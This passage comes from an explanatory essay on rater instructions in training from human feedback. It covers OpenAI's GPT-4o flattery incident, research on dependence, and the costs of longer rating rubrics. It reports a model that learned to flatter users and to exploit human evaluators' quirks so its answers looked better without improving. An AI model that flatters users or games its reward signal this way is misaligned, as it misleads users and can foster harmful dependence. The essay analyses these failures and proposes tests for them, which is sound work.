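Neither change reverses the order by itself, so testing each separately could show no problem. The frank answer still scores 0.6 higher on the main signal in every row. OpenAI has not published its actual weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

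Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged flattery, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No launch evaluation measured flattery. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results, released the model, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

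The user test probably could not have settled the question. If people enjoy flattery, a test based on thumbs ratings and preferences will record more flattery as an improvement. The same kind of feedback had helped to train the model, so the test was likely to have the same bias.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses, and to refine its training and system prompts to steer models away from flattery. It would also add evaluations of flattery to its launch process. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or invented facts could block a release even when user tests looked good. The company also planned to take testers' impressions more seriously and to let some volunteers try new models earlier.

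The incident is not a clean test of rater instructions because user ratings were part of the cause, and users who press a thumb button have no rubric, much like LMArena's voters. OpenAI does not explain how it produced the main signal, which may have included verdicts from raters instructed to avoid rewarding flattery. The case shows that a quality can get worse during training when no launch test measures it, even if the company lists it in its own principles. The incident also involved more than the neglect described in the formal model, because at least one signal probably rewarded flattery directly.

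### Recent evidence on dependence

Flattery could encourage dependence, since people may return to a chatbot that always takes their side. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the concerns that the April update raised. It was already researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not made that work part of its launch process. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's community forum, links to earlier research on emotional well-being among ChatGPT users, including a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

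OpenAI also wrote in May 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Instructions written mainly for summaries, emails and factual questions would give raters little help in judging replies to a user who asks every night whether to leave their partner. A sympathetic answer that might be best on the first night might be a poor one after a month of the same question.

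Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* responded to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". The brief describes flattering models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look better without improving their answers. Such reports can show that some people come to serious harm, but not how often this happens or how much of it comes from training on human feedback. OpenAI's March 2026 account of the Model Spec rejects optimising for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user, but does not explain how a rater would recognise an answer that encourages too much use.

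### The case for a longer list, and its costs

One remedy is to add the missing qualities to the instructions, which could work well for qualities that a rater can see in an answer. HelpSteer2 already had checkboxes for false premises and contradictions. A checkbox for overconfidence would have been easy to add, but raters could have used it properly only when they knew or checked the facts.

Each additional full rating scale takes more time. A sixth scale in the first HelpSteer dataset would have required 37,120 more scores, or 111,360 with three raters per answer. Raters also need training in each new quality. Before working on HelpSteer, they took a course and a test with 35 sample answers, and at least two people reviewed each annotation afterwards. Wang and colleagues point out that as the number of answers grows, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of ratings. Eight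 answers need eight scores for each quality, but comparing every pair takes 28 judgments per quality.

Poorly paid raters are less likely to apply a complicated list of criteria carefully. The raters with the preference vector earned one cent per comparison. If each comparison took 30 seconds, they earned $1.20 an hour, and in those 30 seconds they had to read two answers and balance two criteria that the instructions warned might conflict. A list of six criteria would require a vector of six numbers.

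Longer lists also create more possible conflicts. Three qualities form three pairs that could conflict, six form 15, and Sparrow's 23 rules form 253. Most of those pairs may never cause trouble. For example, a ban on threats hardly ever conflicts with a ban on medical advice. But a rule against flattery could easily conflict with one about kindness when someone shares their first novel, and a rule against dependence could conflict with helpfulness when a lonely person wants to talk.

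DeepMind spared its raters most of these conflicts by showing them one rule at a time. It therefore had to collect separate judgments for each rule, from 284 for sexual aggression to 4,302 for claims of feelings or opinions. Sparrow's reward used the average of its rule scores, so each rule counted for less as the list grew. Adding a rule about flattery, for example, would slightly weaken the rule about threats. If a list grew from five rules to 23, each rule's weight would fall from one fifth to one twenty-third.

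Some qualities show only across many answers, so a rater who judges one answer at a time would miss them. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but after training it was much less likely to answer "I don't know" when a question gave too little information. Its accuracy on such questions fell from 87 to 65 percent, and its mistakes tended to reinforce stereotypes. The test gave the model five worked examples before each question, so ordinary users may have seen a different rate.

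Researchers can look for such patterns outside the rating task. To test for flattery, they could give a model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and check whether the model praises it more when it is the user's. A rater who saw only one of the answers might think the praise was fair. Dependence would take longer to study, because researchers would have to follow people for weeks or months and compare them with others who used the chatbot less or had a different version. Raters who approved every answer in those conversations could still miss that the user had stopped asking anyone else for advice.
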